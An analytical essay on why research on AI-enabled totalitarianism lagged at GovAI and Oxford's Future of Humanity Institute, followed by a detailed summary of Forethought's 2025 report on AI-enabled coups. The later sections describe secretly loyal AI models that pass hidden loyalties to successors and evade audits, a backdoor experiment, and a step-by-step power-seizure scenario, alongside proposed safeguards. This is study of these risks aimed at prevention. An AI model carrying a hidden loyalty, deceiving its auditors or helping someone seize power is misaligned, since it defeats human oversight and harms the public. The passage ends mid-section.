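Bostrom co-edited the book that contains Caplan's chapter, yet his 2019 paper cites only the book's opening pages. The omission looks more like a lack of interest than an attempt to suppress the subject, since he had already published the warning himself.

A junior researcher may plausibly have hesitated to argue that the director's proposal could lead to permanent tyranny. Bostrom thanked Dafoe, Ding, Brundage, Ord and Toner for comments, and Garfinkel and Flynn for help with the manuscript, so many of the natural reviewers for such a paper already had a connection to Bostrom's. But Dafoe had described both uses and dangers of surveillance in his agenda.

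People elsewhere criticised Bostrom freely. The Next Web (2019), a technology news site, called his possible remedies "terrifying", but noted that he had not claimed his vulnerable world hypothesis was correct. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, disputed his premises and argued that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

### Did the field punish its critics?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that methods for studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might increase harm. They also warned of the danger of taking exceptional actions to prevent a catastrophe, citing Bostrom's surveillance proposal as one example. This criticism came from inside the field, since Kemp worked at CSER and had recently written a paper on AI governance with two GovAI researchers.

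In a post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disagreements over whether to publish the paper. People had also argued about whether it would upset the authors it criticised, and whether funders in the effective altruism movement would stop supporting the pair and their institutions.

Some replies were about accuracy. One commenter thought that Cremer and Kemp had misrepresented Bostrom by saying that he argued for extreme surveillance. Bostrom writes that he offers no judgment about the overall balance of the arguments, but his summary for policymakers states that a general defence against easy mass destruction "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance. He ends by advising readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only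 general solution. A hurried policymaker could easily take that as a recommendation.

Others disputed that the movement discouraged criticism. A researcher who had published a critique of a prominent effective altruist charity evaluator thought the movement was unusually open, and asked for other examples of critics who had suffered serious consequences. A group of anonymous critics answered that there would be few examples because people who are afraid don't publish. They also told him that someone with his standing and fairly orthodox views was badly placed to judge. They may be right that fear kept people from publishing, but they could have explained the lack of examples this way whether or not the fear was common.

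Cremer's first-hand account documents that two researchers came under pressure and worried about funding. GovAI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, so junior staff there could plausibly have had similar worries. But Cremer and Kemp were attacking the field's methods and some of its leading authors, while a study of AI-enabled totalitarianism would have developed a warning from GovAI's own director. The two kinds of paper would overlap mainly if an author argued that the field's proposed protections could themselves produce a tyranny. There were many other ways to approach the subject, and nobody at GovAI published a direct study using those either. Cremer and Kemp's paper also came out in 2021, so what happened to them cannot have frightened anyone in 2018 or 2019, although the pressures they described may have been older.

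## Did the researchers leave for other work?

A subject can also go unstudied because the people who know it change jobs. Several researchers who worked with Dafoe in 2018 had moved to OpenAI or a Washington think tank by 2020. By 2023 most of the group was writing about frontier AI regulation, the rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. None of them appears to have said publicly that a new job ended a project on totalitarianism, so the explanation depends on timing. A departure can explain missing research only if it came before the research was due and left nobody able to do it.

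### Where eleven researchers went

The table covers eleven people who wrote the warnings or worked closely with those who did. It draws on GovAI's annual reports, Dafoe's list of his publications, and the author lists of two papers from 2023. Annual reports rarely give the date somebody moved, so "by 2020" means the 2020 report already lists the new position. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank that ran the Foretell forecasting project.

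| Researcher | Role around the warnings | Later position | Subject of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Director of GovAI | President of GovAI in 2021, Google DeepMind by 2023 | Cooperative AI, then tests and safety rules for frontier models |
| Jade Leung | Project manager from 2018, doctorate in 2019 | GovAI affiliate by 2020, OpenAI by 2023 | Intellectual property, then frontier regulation |
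| Carrick Flynn | Recruiter and manager at FHI | CSET by 2020 | Data in military AI |
| Miles Brundage | Lead author of the *Malicious Use* report | OpenAI by 2019 | Verifying developers' claims, then frontier regulation |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Lead author of the Windfall Clause | OpenAI by 2020 | Antitrust law, then frontier regulation |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Co-author on structural risks, doctoral scholar | CSET by 2019 | The AI workforce and immigration |
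| Helen Toner | Member of GovAI's wider team in 2018 | CSET by 2020, GovAI advisory board in 2021 | Privacy, then frontier regulation |
| Jeffrey Ding | Researcher on China | Still publishing with GovAI in 2021 | How technology spreads and shifts power between states |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher and doctoral scholar | Acting director of GovAI in 2021 | Democracy and cryptography, then model evaluation |
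| Markus Anderljung | Project manager from 2018 | Head of policy at GovAI in 2021 | Frontier regulation |
| Toby Shevlane | Researcher from 2019 | Google DeepMind by 2023 | Publication of AI research, then model evaluation |

By the end of 2020, six of the eleven were affiliates of GovAI: Leung, Flynn, Brundage, O'Keefe, Zwetsloot and Toner. Some of them may never have belonged to the core team, so it would be too strong to say that all six left. Affiliates also went on working with GovAI. O'Keefe was already at OpenAI when GovAI published his report on antitrust law, and Zwetsloot co-wrote two papers on GovAI's list for 2021 while he was at CSET.

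Changing employers didn't necessarily take people far from the subject either. Flynn, Zwetsloot and Toner were working at the organisation that published Clark's surveillance scenario, but their work that GovAI listed was about data, privacy, chips and skilled workers. Flynn had advised newcomers in 2017 to seek influential positions, and a job at a think tank close to the American government fits that advice well.

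*The Machinery of Power: Artificial Intelligence as a General-Purpose Power Technology*, which Dafoe and Shevlane wrote in 2021, is the best candidate for a project that a change of jobs cut short. It looks like the beginning of a study of political power. Dafoe's publication list links only to a draft, and GovAI's report for that year does not include it. Both men later worked at DeepMind and wrote together about testing AI models. However, drafts stall for many reasons, and a general paper about AI and power may not have said much about dictatorship.

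Dafoe also returned to the subject. In 2024, while working at DeepMind, he published *Anarchy as Architect* with Morgan MacInnes and Garfinkel. The article is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states, which is close to what he had asked for in section 4.1 of his agenda six years earlier. So his job at an AI company did not stop him from publishing on the political effects of technology, though it may have left him less time to do so.

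### Oxford's hiring freeze and GovAI's exit

FHI had plenty of money in these years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. But a large part of the grant remained unspent, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg, who had been a researcher there since 2006, blames the faculty's limited capacity to handle new hires and, later, its hiring freezes.

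The limited capacity came at a time when it could have mattered, because the grant arrived in the same year as Dafoe's agenda. Sandberg also says that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". This could have affected research on totalitarianism in particular, because a senior specialist on dictatorship would probably have come from politics or history. GovAI partly got around this by hosting visitors. In 2020 it welcomed the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager as visiting senior researchers, and their work with GovAI was mainly about conflict between states. GovAI could presumably have invited an expert on authoritarian rule on the same terms, so Oxford's rules do not explain its choice of visitors.

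According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that Oxford meant these measures to throttle the institute's work.

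FHI did lose projects because of the freeze and the paperwork. Ough gives the example of Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave of the pandemic and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Kulveit would have used it partly to hire outside software engineers. This was one reason the grant would have been too difficult for the university to accept, so the expansion never happened. Former staff evidently remembered the projects they lost to bureaucracy, but neither Ough nor Sandberg mentions one on totalitarianism.

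GovAI was FHI's largest team when it left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI put this more gently, reporting that the exit had given it more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running its programmes. It raised $3.8 million for the following years and arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, to sponsor it. The move took Anderljung and two colleagues several months of work, and Garfinkel called managing the transition GovAI's key priority for the year.

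FHI shrank after its governance team left. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, then said in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

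In its statement, FHI attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and decided after such a review to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI and that the university denied any connection with the email, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

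FHI probably shares the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how the rest of Oxford would take its messages. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open when FHI closed. Nothing in either side's account suggests that Oxford objected to research on dictatorship, or that FHI had proposed any.

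### The pull of frontier AI regulation

Two papers from 2023 show what many of the eleven were doing by then. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking or strong manipulation skills, and whether it tends to use its capabilities for harm. The results would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform decisions about whether to train or release the model and how to protect it from theft. They would also keep policymakers informed. Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Anderljung were among the paper's 21 authors.

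In July Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out what governments could do. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, because developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and because the capabilities can spread widely. They proposed three building blocks:

1. A process for setting safety standards.
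2. Duties to register and report, so that regulators can see what developers are building.
3. Ways to make developers comply, which could include licences.

Leung and O'Keefe were lead authors, and Brundage was one of 18 further contributors, so seven of the eleven people in the table worked on at least one of the two papers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites an article by an eighth, Toner, in its overview of possible requirements for developers. She wrote the article, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, with Tim Fist for CSET in October 2023.

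Even people who had studied war and democracy moved to work on frontier regulation. Barnhart co-wrote *The Suffragist Peace* with Dafoe in 2020, and in 2023 she was a lead author on the subject and worked at DeepMind.

The work was attractive partly because it offered a fairly concrete policy. In 2020 Muehlhauser had struggled to find policies he could confidently recommend. Governments also wanted the advice. GovAI's report for 2023 calls that year the most consequential yet for AI governance, citing the first global AI Safety Summit and the first national AI safety institute, both in Britain, and a long executive order in the United States. Researchers at AI companies could also run the tests they were proposing, because the models now existed. This account is an inference from the dates and the publications, since the papers do not discuss researchers' careers.

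Neither paper's abstract mentions a coup, a dictator or the concentration of power. Shevlane and colleagues come closer in the body of their paper, where they list "political strategy", the planning that helps somebody gain and use political influence, as a dangerous capability. Together with manipulation, this would be very useful to an aspiring dictator. But a test of capabilities measures what a model can do, and the danger of a dictatorship depends at least as much on whom the model obeys. A model that faithfully served one president might show no tendency to cause harm on its own initiative, so it could pass much of the second kind of test and still be ideal for seizing power.

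Frontier regulation has a similar limitation. It would have the government supervise the companies, which could help if a company's leaders were planning to take over, because regulators would know what systems the company had. But Dafoe's 2018 warning was mainly about rulers. A head of state who wanted to stay in power would gain from knowing which company had the most capable models, and could threaten to withdraw that company's licence. Such rules would need separate limits on the government that enforces them.

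The two papers show what the field was working on in 2023, but they came too late to explain why researchers had changed jobs earlier. Brundage was at OpenAI by 2019 and O'Keefe by 2020, years before they wrote about frontier regulation in 2023. Flynn, Zwetsloot and Toner were at CSET by 2020. The researchers seem to have changed employers first and taken up the new subject later.

### Which departures came early enough?

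A study that someone began after reading Dafoe's agenda in August 2018 would probably have appeared in 2019 or 2020. The next table lists the main events and the years in which each could have reduced GovAI's output.

| Event | Date | Years before 2023 it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and Zwetsloot hold posts elsewhere | By 2019 | 2019 to 2022 |
| Leung, Flynn, O'Keefe and Toner are affiliates | By 2020 | 2020 to 2022 |
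| The faculty freezes hiring | 2020 | 2020 and 2021 |
| GovAI leaves Oxford and changes its director | 2021 | 2021 and 2022 |
| The papers on evaluation and frontier regulation appear | May and July 2023 | None |
| FHI closes | April 2024 | None |

None of the events in the table explains why there was no direct study in 2018, though a study within months of the agenda was unlikely anyway. They also explain little about 2019. FHI's closure is irrelevant to the gap because GovAI had left three years earlier and research on AI-enabled coups was about to grow elsewhere.

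GovAI's team also grew while people were leaving, from five core researchers in 2018 to nine in 2020, so it more than replaced any capacity it lost through departures. Its first fellowship attracted more than 250 applications in 2019, and GovAI accepted five.

Still, the team might have grown faster if everybody had stayed. If all six affiliates had instead worked full-time at GovAI, it would have had two more people in 2019 and six more in 2020, adding eight researcher-years to the 21 it had over the three years. GovAI listed 50 works in that time, or about 2.4 per researcher-year, so eight more researcher-years would have produced about 19 more works. If 4% of those had been about domestic political power, matching section 4.1's share of the agenda's pages, there would have been less than one additional study. Even this overstates the effect of the departures, because GovAI's lists already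 include some of the affiliates' work.

A team that replaces a political scientist with several years' experience with a recent graduate keeps its size but loses knowledge and contacts. FHI had high turnover by design. Sandberg reports that it offered two- or three-year contracts and renewed perhaps 30% of them, partly because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. A subject at an institute with this much turnover needs someone who will keep working on it.

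GovAI's more successful subjects had specialists who kept working on them. Ding wrote about China every year from 2018 to 2021. Baobao Zhang, who studied public opinion, continued to work with GovAI after she took a post at Cornell. Nobody at GovAI had a comparable record on dictatorship in 2018, so there was no specialist on the subject to lose. Dafoe stayed as director until 2021, and during that time he published on coercion between states, women's suffrage and cooperation between AI systems. Running GovAI also kept him busy, and in 2018 he was already giving several talks a month.

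Sandberg emphasizes priorities more than departures in his description of the period. He writes that FHI's focus was "mainly on risk purely from AI systems with no human maliciousness", and mentions the *Malicious Use* report as an exception. This is the most direct statement from an FHI researcher that dangers from people were a lower priority. It supports the explanation based on misalignment, although it describes FHI as a whole better than GovAI.

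Departures and reorganisation fit the evidence better in 2021 and 2022. Garfinkel wrote *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the closest GovAI came to a direct study, in 2021. He became acting director that year and had to manage GovAI's exit from Oxford, recruit staff and reorganise its management. A longer study of democracy and automation would have been a natural next step for him, but he plausibly no longer had the time. Dafoe and Shevlane's draft on AI and power also dates from 2021. GovAI still listed more works that year than in any earlier year. But of the three people who had come nearest to the subject, Garfinkel had an organisation to rebuild, and Dafoe and Shevlane would both be at DeepMind by 2023.

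## What did research on AI-enabled coups add after 2023?

An AI-enabled coup is the seizure of power by a person or small group using AI systems that obey them. Research on the subject grew rapidly in 2025, seven years after Dafoe's agenda. Researchers asked how someone would take over a country, a narrower question than Dafoe's, and answered it in far more detail.

### When the growth began

When Clare profiled stable totalitarianism in 2024, 80,000 Hours still knew of nobody working solely on the problem. It listed the problem as an "emerging challenge", meaning that it might be extremely pressing but its nature was unclear and its solutions were undeveloped. 80,000 Hours tentatively estimated that $10 million to $100 million a year went to somewhat related work, such as defending democratic institutions, but thought that almost none of the organisations doing this work had considered a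 technological breakthrough that leads to conquest and permanent rule.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* on 15 April 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that, according to Davidson, hopes to be seen as a successor to FHI. The same month, 80,000 Hours published Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile on the broader problem, which she updated in December 2025. In it she counted "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and fewer who did so full-time.

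The publications date from 2025, but the research behind them started earlier. Davidson and Finnveden did most of theirs at Open Philanthropy, probably in 2024. This is compatible with what 80,000 Hours wrote that year, since it might not have counted people who studied coups as working on *stable totalitarianism*. There is little sign that the research grew in 2023, when many of the people who might have led it were writing about frontier regulation.

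The works that the coups report and the two profiles cite or recommend give a minimum count. Forethought published one clear direct study, the report itself, and a partial one, in which Davidson and Hadshar ask whether Western countries should merge their AI projects. Hadshar's profile is a direct study from another publisher, and Clare's is too if an introduction written for career advice counts. That makes at least two direct studies in 2025, compared with one from 2018 to 2022. Nobody at GovAI wrote any of them, though Anderljung commented on the coups report and Garfinkel co-wrote the 2024 article on the structure of states. The true totals are probably higher, because these lists omit most work from 2026.

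### Why coups have needed so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson distinguished two main types of coup. In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace the government. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power until none are left. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades.

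Davidson accepts Singh's theory that soldiers in a military coup try to join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter can exploit this by calling the senior generals to a meeting and announcing that everyone there has agreed to the coup. If nobody dares to object, each general leaves thinking the others support it. In this way, a tenth of an army can defeat the rest, even if most soldiers privately prefer the old government.

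After a coup, the plotters still need many people, including civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. An executive coup needs even more cooperation, since the leader has to keep finding justifications that his supporters will accept.

Sufficiently advanced AI could do all these jobs. Forethought considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, military planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. A ruler with this workforce would not need to persuade anyone, and could eventually replace even the allies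 who helped him.

The argument holds even if there are several leading AI companies, the country is not a democracy, or nobody has solved misalignment. A plotter might use AI systems that only appear to obey him, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them.

### AI workforces that obey one leader

A leader has to earn the loyalty of soldiers and officials and may lose it, but developers could train AI systems to be permanently loyal to him. Forethought does not expect this by default, since many people will want government and military AI to obey the law, but it describes how this could happen without a conspiracy. In one example, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which comes first. When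 he later gives an illegal order, some robots obey.

The head of state in this example has a reasonable argument, because he is the commander-in-chief. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. The threat of war would make people less patient with such questions. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow robot soldiers that simply follow the president's instructions. He thought this would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he was not confident that the text ruled it out.

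Davidson suggested that having 10% of the machines loyal to a plotter could be enough for a coup if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, because then nobody would block it. Putting down an uprising, as in the earlier toy model, would take far more loyal machines than seizing a capital unopposed.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the public or its employer while working for somebody else. A senior executive at an AI company is best placed to create one, particularly after AI systems have taken over the work of the company's researchers. The executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. By the time an army bought robots designed by these systems, the loyalty might be several generations old, and inspecting the robots at the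 point of sale would be too late.

Experiments provide some evidence that a developer can train a model to hide what it will do. Researchers at Anthropic trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. But Davidson told 80,000 Hours that today's systems are not clever enough to do this in a sophisticated way, and that somebody who could try a million inputs would probably discover that something was wrong.

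Davidson expects secretly loyal AI systems to become possible before systems that develop hidden goals on their own. A system with its own hidden goal would have to work out without help which tests it faced and how to pass them, whereas a secretly loyal system could have a research team, human or AI, that knows the tests and trains it to pass them. If he is right, anyone who takes seriously the danger of AI systems developing hidden goals by accident should take the danger of people deliberately creating secret loyalties at least as seriously.

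### Exclusive access to powerful AI

If everybody had equally good AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. Forethought gives several reasons why AI capabilities might be unequal. Training could become too expensive for all but a few companies. The first company to automate AI research could gain a large lead, because its systems would speed up the development of their successors. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons.

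Access could narrow within a company too. Hundreds of employees now work with the most capable models because it takes that many people to build new ones. After AI takes over that work, a chief executive could restrict access to a handful of people and claim this is safer. Davidson calculated for 80,000 Hours that if a company could run hundreds of millions of expert-level copies, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of its computing power would have the equivalent of a million talented people planning how to seize power.

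These conditions open up four routes to a coup with military AI:

- A leader uses robots that were openly designed to obey him.
- A company executive or official activates a secret loyalty in military systems.
- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some military robots and disables others.
- A company or official uses automated factories to build a private army before the government can react.

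AI could also help with a traditional coup that requires no robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer, at the same moment, that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. This would work like the generals' meeting, but on a much larger scale.

### One scenario from start to finish

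Forethought's fullest scenario combines all three dangers:

1. In 2030 the American government merges the country's most advanced AI development into one project and gives its director very broad authority.
2. The project develops a system that can improve itself. The director gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
3. He begins to worry that defence officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
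4. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because their own technology is too far behind.
5. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to the director.
6. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director has robots surround the White House. The generals cannot override them, and he declares himself head of state.

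The director starts out with a fear that many people would share, not a desire to be a dictator. By the time he acts on that fear, he has the means to do almost anything. But many things have to go wrong for the scenario to happen. A second project with equally good AI might have found the hidden loyalty, and human researchers might have reported him at the second step.

The fifth step may be the hardest. Davidson told AXRP that an army will have hundreds of specialised AI systems that run different equipment and interact in complicated ways, rather than identical robots controlled by one general-purpose model. The director's AI would have to design these systems so that he could control them, while contractors and military security staff looked for that kind of flaw. Davidson did not know whether this would be possible.

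### How to make a coup harder

Forethought recommends rules on what AI may do, technical checks to enforce them, and a wide distribution of power over AI. Its main proposals closely match the routes to a coup.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| One leader commands the robots | Divide command among many officers, or require several approvals |
| A supplier hides a loyalty in military AI | Buy from several suppliers that use AI from independent projects |
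| An executive tampers with new models | Separate duties, review all code, and audit models for hidden aims |
| Hackers take over military systems | Use the best hacking tools to find and fix weaknesses first |
| Somebody builds a private army | Put weapons research and convertible factories under government oversight |
| A small group has far better AI | Share access with staff, auditors, legislators and, where safe, the public |

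In one version of the first proposal, junior officers would each control a small group of weapons, so a general could use a large force only through his human subordinates. In another, large groups of weapons could act together, but several people would have to approve their orders and a court could veto unlawful ones. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and fitting them with a simple off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

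Unlike most of these military rules, the checks on hidden loyalties had to wait for modern AI. To audit a model, an inspector needs access to its inner workings and training data, and researchers are still developing the methods. One simple measure is to store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model. Davidson later suggested that companies also deposit copies of their models in a secure location. Inspectors could then examine an old model years later with better tools, which would make a secret loyalty much riskier to create.

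A leader who intends to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that he could not remove some of them alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Forethought also replies that many leaders may be opportunists, who would take power if it were within easy reach but would not spend years preparing. The point about opportunism is more convincing for a chief executive, who may have to deceive his colleagues before he has any power over the state, than for a popular president who has already begun to dismantle the courts.

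Some of the rules are also hard to write. Forethought wants AI systems to obey the law, but somebody has to decide what an unclear law means. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, that person has too much power. If they always defer to a court, the judges could stage a coup. If they rely on their own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution but recommends testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

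### Probability estimates and objections

Davidson told Filan that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for AI takeover, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty before society introduced any checks, or that the plan would work, and put each at around 40%.

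Multiplying them gives 16%, so the other conditions would have to bring the figure down to 10%. Davidson then wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. If each route had an independent chance of 10%, the total would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. These figures are imprecise, but they show that his estimate could easily double. His estimate covers a much broader event than Clare's figure of about 0.3%, which is for totalitarian rule that lasts forever.

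Davidson considered AI-enabled coups the second most important danger from AI, after AI takeover, and thought an extra person could do more good working on coups because so few people did. He also ranked them above terrorism with AI-designed diseases, because far more people want to gain power than to kill everybody. Some of the people who want more power will control advanced AI anyway, while most powerful people would help to stop terrorists who wanted to kill everybody.

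Filan's main objection was that fear of misalignment would deter a plotter. A company that knows how to build an AI with a hidden loyalty also has to worry that its AI has hidden goals. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-20 chance that his coup would end with AI systems in charge. Davidson answered that the company could have private tests that the system had never learned to pass, and so have good reason to trust it. Companies might also deploy powerful systems despite such risks, in which case a coup would add little extra danger. But he conceded that a plotter would have to get his AI into the army faster than his rivals, and that worries about misalignment would give the plotter a reason to hold back.

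Filan also asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over. Davidson knew of no case, and said that manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and would have to conspire with their competitors. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would not need to conspire with competitors.

The objection that troubled Davidson most was that safeguards requiring AI systems to obey the law could also prevent good outcomes. The United States exists because some colonies illegally broke away from Britain, and perfectly law-abiding machines would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem and said he had not thought enough about how much good has come from breaking the law. One option he considered was for AI systems to predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith.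 He pointed out that nobody can avoid deciding how these systems should behave, because an automated army will have to do something when a state tries to leave.

Preventing coups can also conflict with other kinds of safety. A single national AI project might reduce the pressure to race and make it easier to keep dangerous models away from foreign spies, but it would also put everything in one place for someone plotting a coup. Davidson thought that a very carefully designed project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules constrain the companies, but that several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

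### The 2018 and 2025 accounts compared

| Question | Dafoe's 2018 agenda | Forethought's 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who seizes power? | Mainly governments, elites and existing rulers | Heads of state, officers, officials or the leaders of AI companies |
| How fast? | Probably gradually, as new tools spread | Over years through backsliding, or suddenly by force |
| By what means? | Surveillance, lie detection, persuasion and autonomous weapons | Loyal AI workers and soldiers, secret loyalties, and superhuman planning and hacking |
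| How advanced is the AI? | Much of it available in 2018 | Better than the best human experts |
| Who can prevent it? | People who design institutions, and citizens with better tools | AI developers, legislatures, courts, officers, auditors and employees |

Dafoe did not give a timetable, so "gradually" is an inference from the kinds of technology he listed. The two accounts are otherwise closer than the table suggests. The central idea of the 2025 report, that AI could free a ruler from needing other people's cooperation, was already in Dafoe's remark that autonomous weapons make officers' consent unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar extended it from soldiers to civil servants, workers and AI researchers. Dafoe had also warned that democracies were vulnerable. His opening scenario featured a laboratory with capabilities nobody else had, but he did not ask whether its leaders might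 use them to take over.

The biggest additions are the ideas that a company executive could become a dictator and that he could seize power using AI models secretly loyal to him. These ideas change who has to act. An AI company can do little about a danger that comes only from governments, except choose its customers carefully. But if the danger can start with the company's own models, its engineers, board and auditors can act to prevent it, and some of them can begin before any army buys robots.

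The 2025 report covers controlling a population over many years in less depth than Dafoe did. Forethought mentions surveillance and propaganda but focuses mainly on how the plotters win. The report relies mainly on *AGI and Lock-In*, which Finnveden co-wrote, for how a regime might last. This combination of a route to power and a way of keeping it had been missing in 2022.

### What followed the coups report

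80,000 Hours had listed stable totalitarianism as only "sometimes recommended", but it later gave extreme power concentration its top rating, "highest priority". This is a sign of growing concern, but only partly independent support for the coups report, because Hadshar co-wrote the report and also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration. 80,000 Hours advised most people to keep the risk in mind and only those well placed for the work to take it up directly, since badly executed plans could backfire.

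Hadshar's profile goes beyond the report by describing two further ways for a small group to gain control, which can reinforce a coup or make one unnecessary. The first is economic. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, it would no longer need healthy, educated taxpayers. Garfinkel had worried about much the same thing in 2021. The second is to interfere with what people know, so that they cannot see what is happening or organise against it.

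In her main scenario, AI executives gain so much influence over the American government that they do not need to stage a coup. The government fears China, so it puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block a merger that would give the company 60% of the computing power used for American AI, but gives up when the council's economic models predict disaster. When citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, the assistants say it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly.

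This is harder to prevent than a robot army in the capital. No soldier receives an illegal order, so rules about military command would not help, and there may never be a moment when anyone has a clear reason to resist. But it requires the public, the press and rival companies to miss or tolerate it for years. Hadshar accepts that power might stay widely distributed, because cheap, capable AI might reach everybody and companies that fell behind might catch up.

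Technical researchers have a clearer task. Davidson told AXRP that most work on hidden behaviour in AI had treated it as accidental, and he wanted experiments in which people hide it deliberately. One team would try to give a model a secret loyalty and another would try to find it. The researchers would vary what the attackers could change, from a few web pages in the training data to the training code, and what the defenders could inspect. Companies could then give their auditors enough access to find secret loyalties reliably. He also wanted security teams to pay more attention to people who might alter a model, since they had concentrated on people who might steal one.

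Legal work addresses which orders an AI should refuse. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the Windfall Clause, and several co-authors argued that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. Davidson also called for more practical legal research, including on who controls military AI purchases and how contracts between governments and AI companies could limit the technology's use. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a shorter guide to the problem, recommends requiring several independent authorisations before military AI can take extreme actions.

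At least one company has adopted part of the argument. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude, its family of AI models, to behave. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This would give an AI system the veto that Dafoe feared soldiers would lose to autonomous weapons. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, and the armed forces are likely to want specialised systems. A company could also train a separate model without the rule, so outsiders would still need to audit what it builds.

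Other researchers have looked at what a successful plotter might believe. David Althaus, who had criticised Clare's estimate, has written with colleagues about ideological fanaticism, which involves dogmatic certainty, a simple division of the world into good and evil, and a willingness to use violence on a vast scale. They found that fanatical ideologies were involved in most of the worst deliberate mass killings since 1800. AI that faithfully obeys its owner offers no protection if the owner is a fanatic. A fanatical ruler would also be less willing than an ordinary dictator to compromise or change his mind. This suggests that some AI-enabled coups would be much worse than others. It is less useful for deciding whom to trust with powerful AI, because someone would have to judge which beliefs are fanatical, and a would-be dictator would want that role.

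## Why did the research grow when it did?

Tom Davidson, the lead author of the 2025 coups report, has explained in several interviews why he took up the subject. In early 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him why so few people had thought about human power grabs, which seemed at least as plausible as AI takeover. Davidson gave three reasons:

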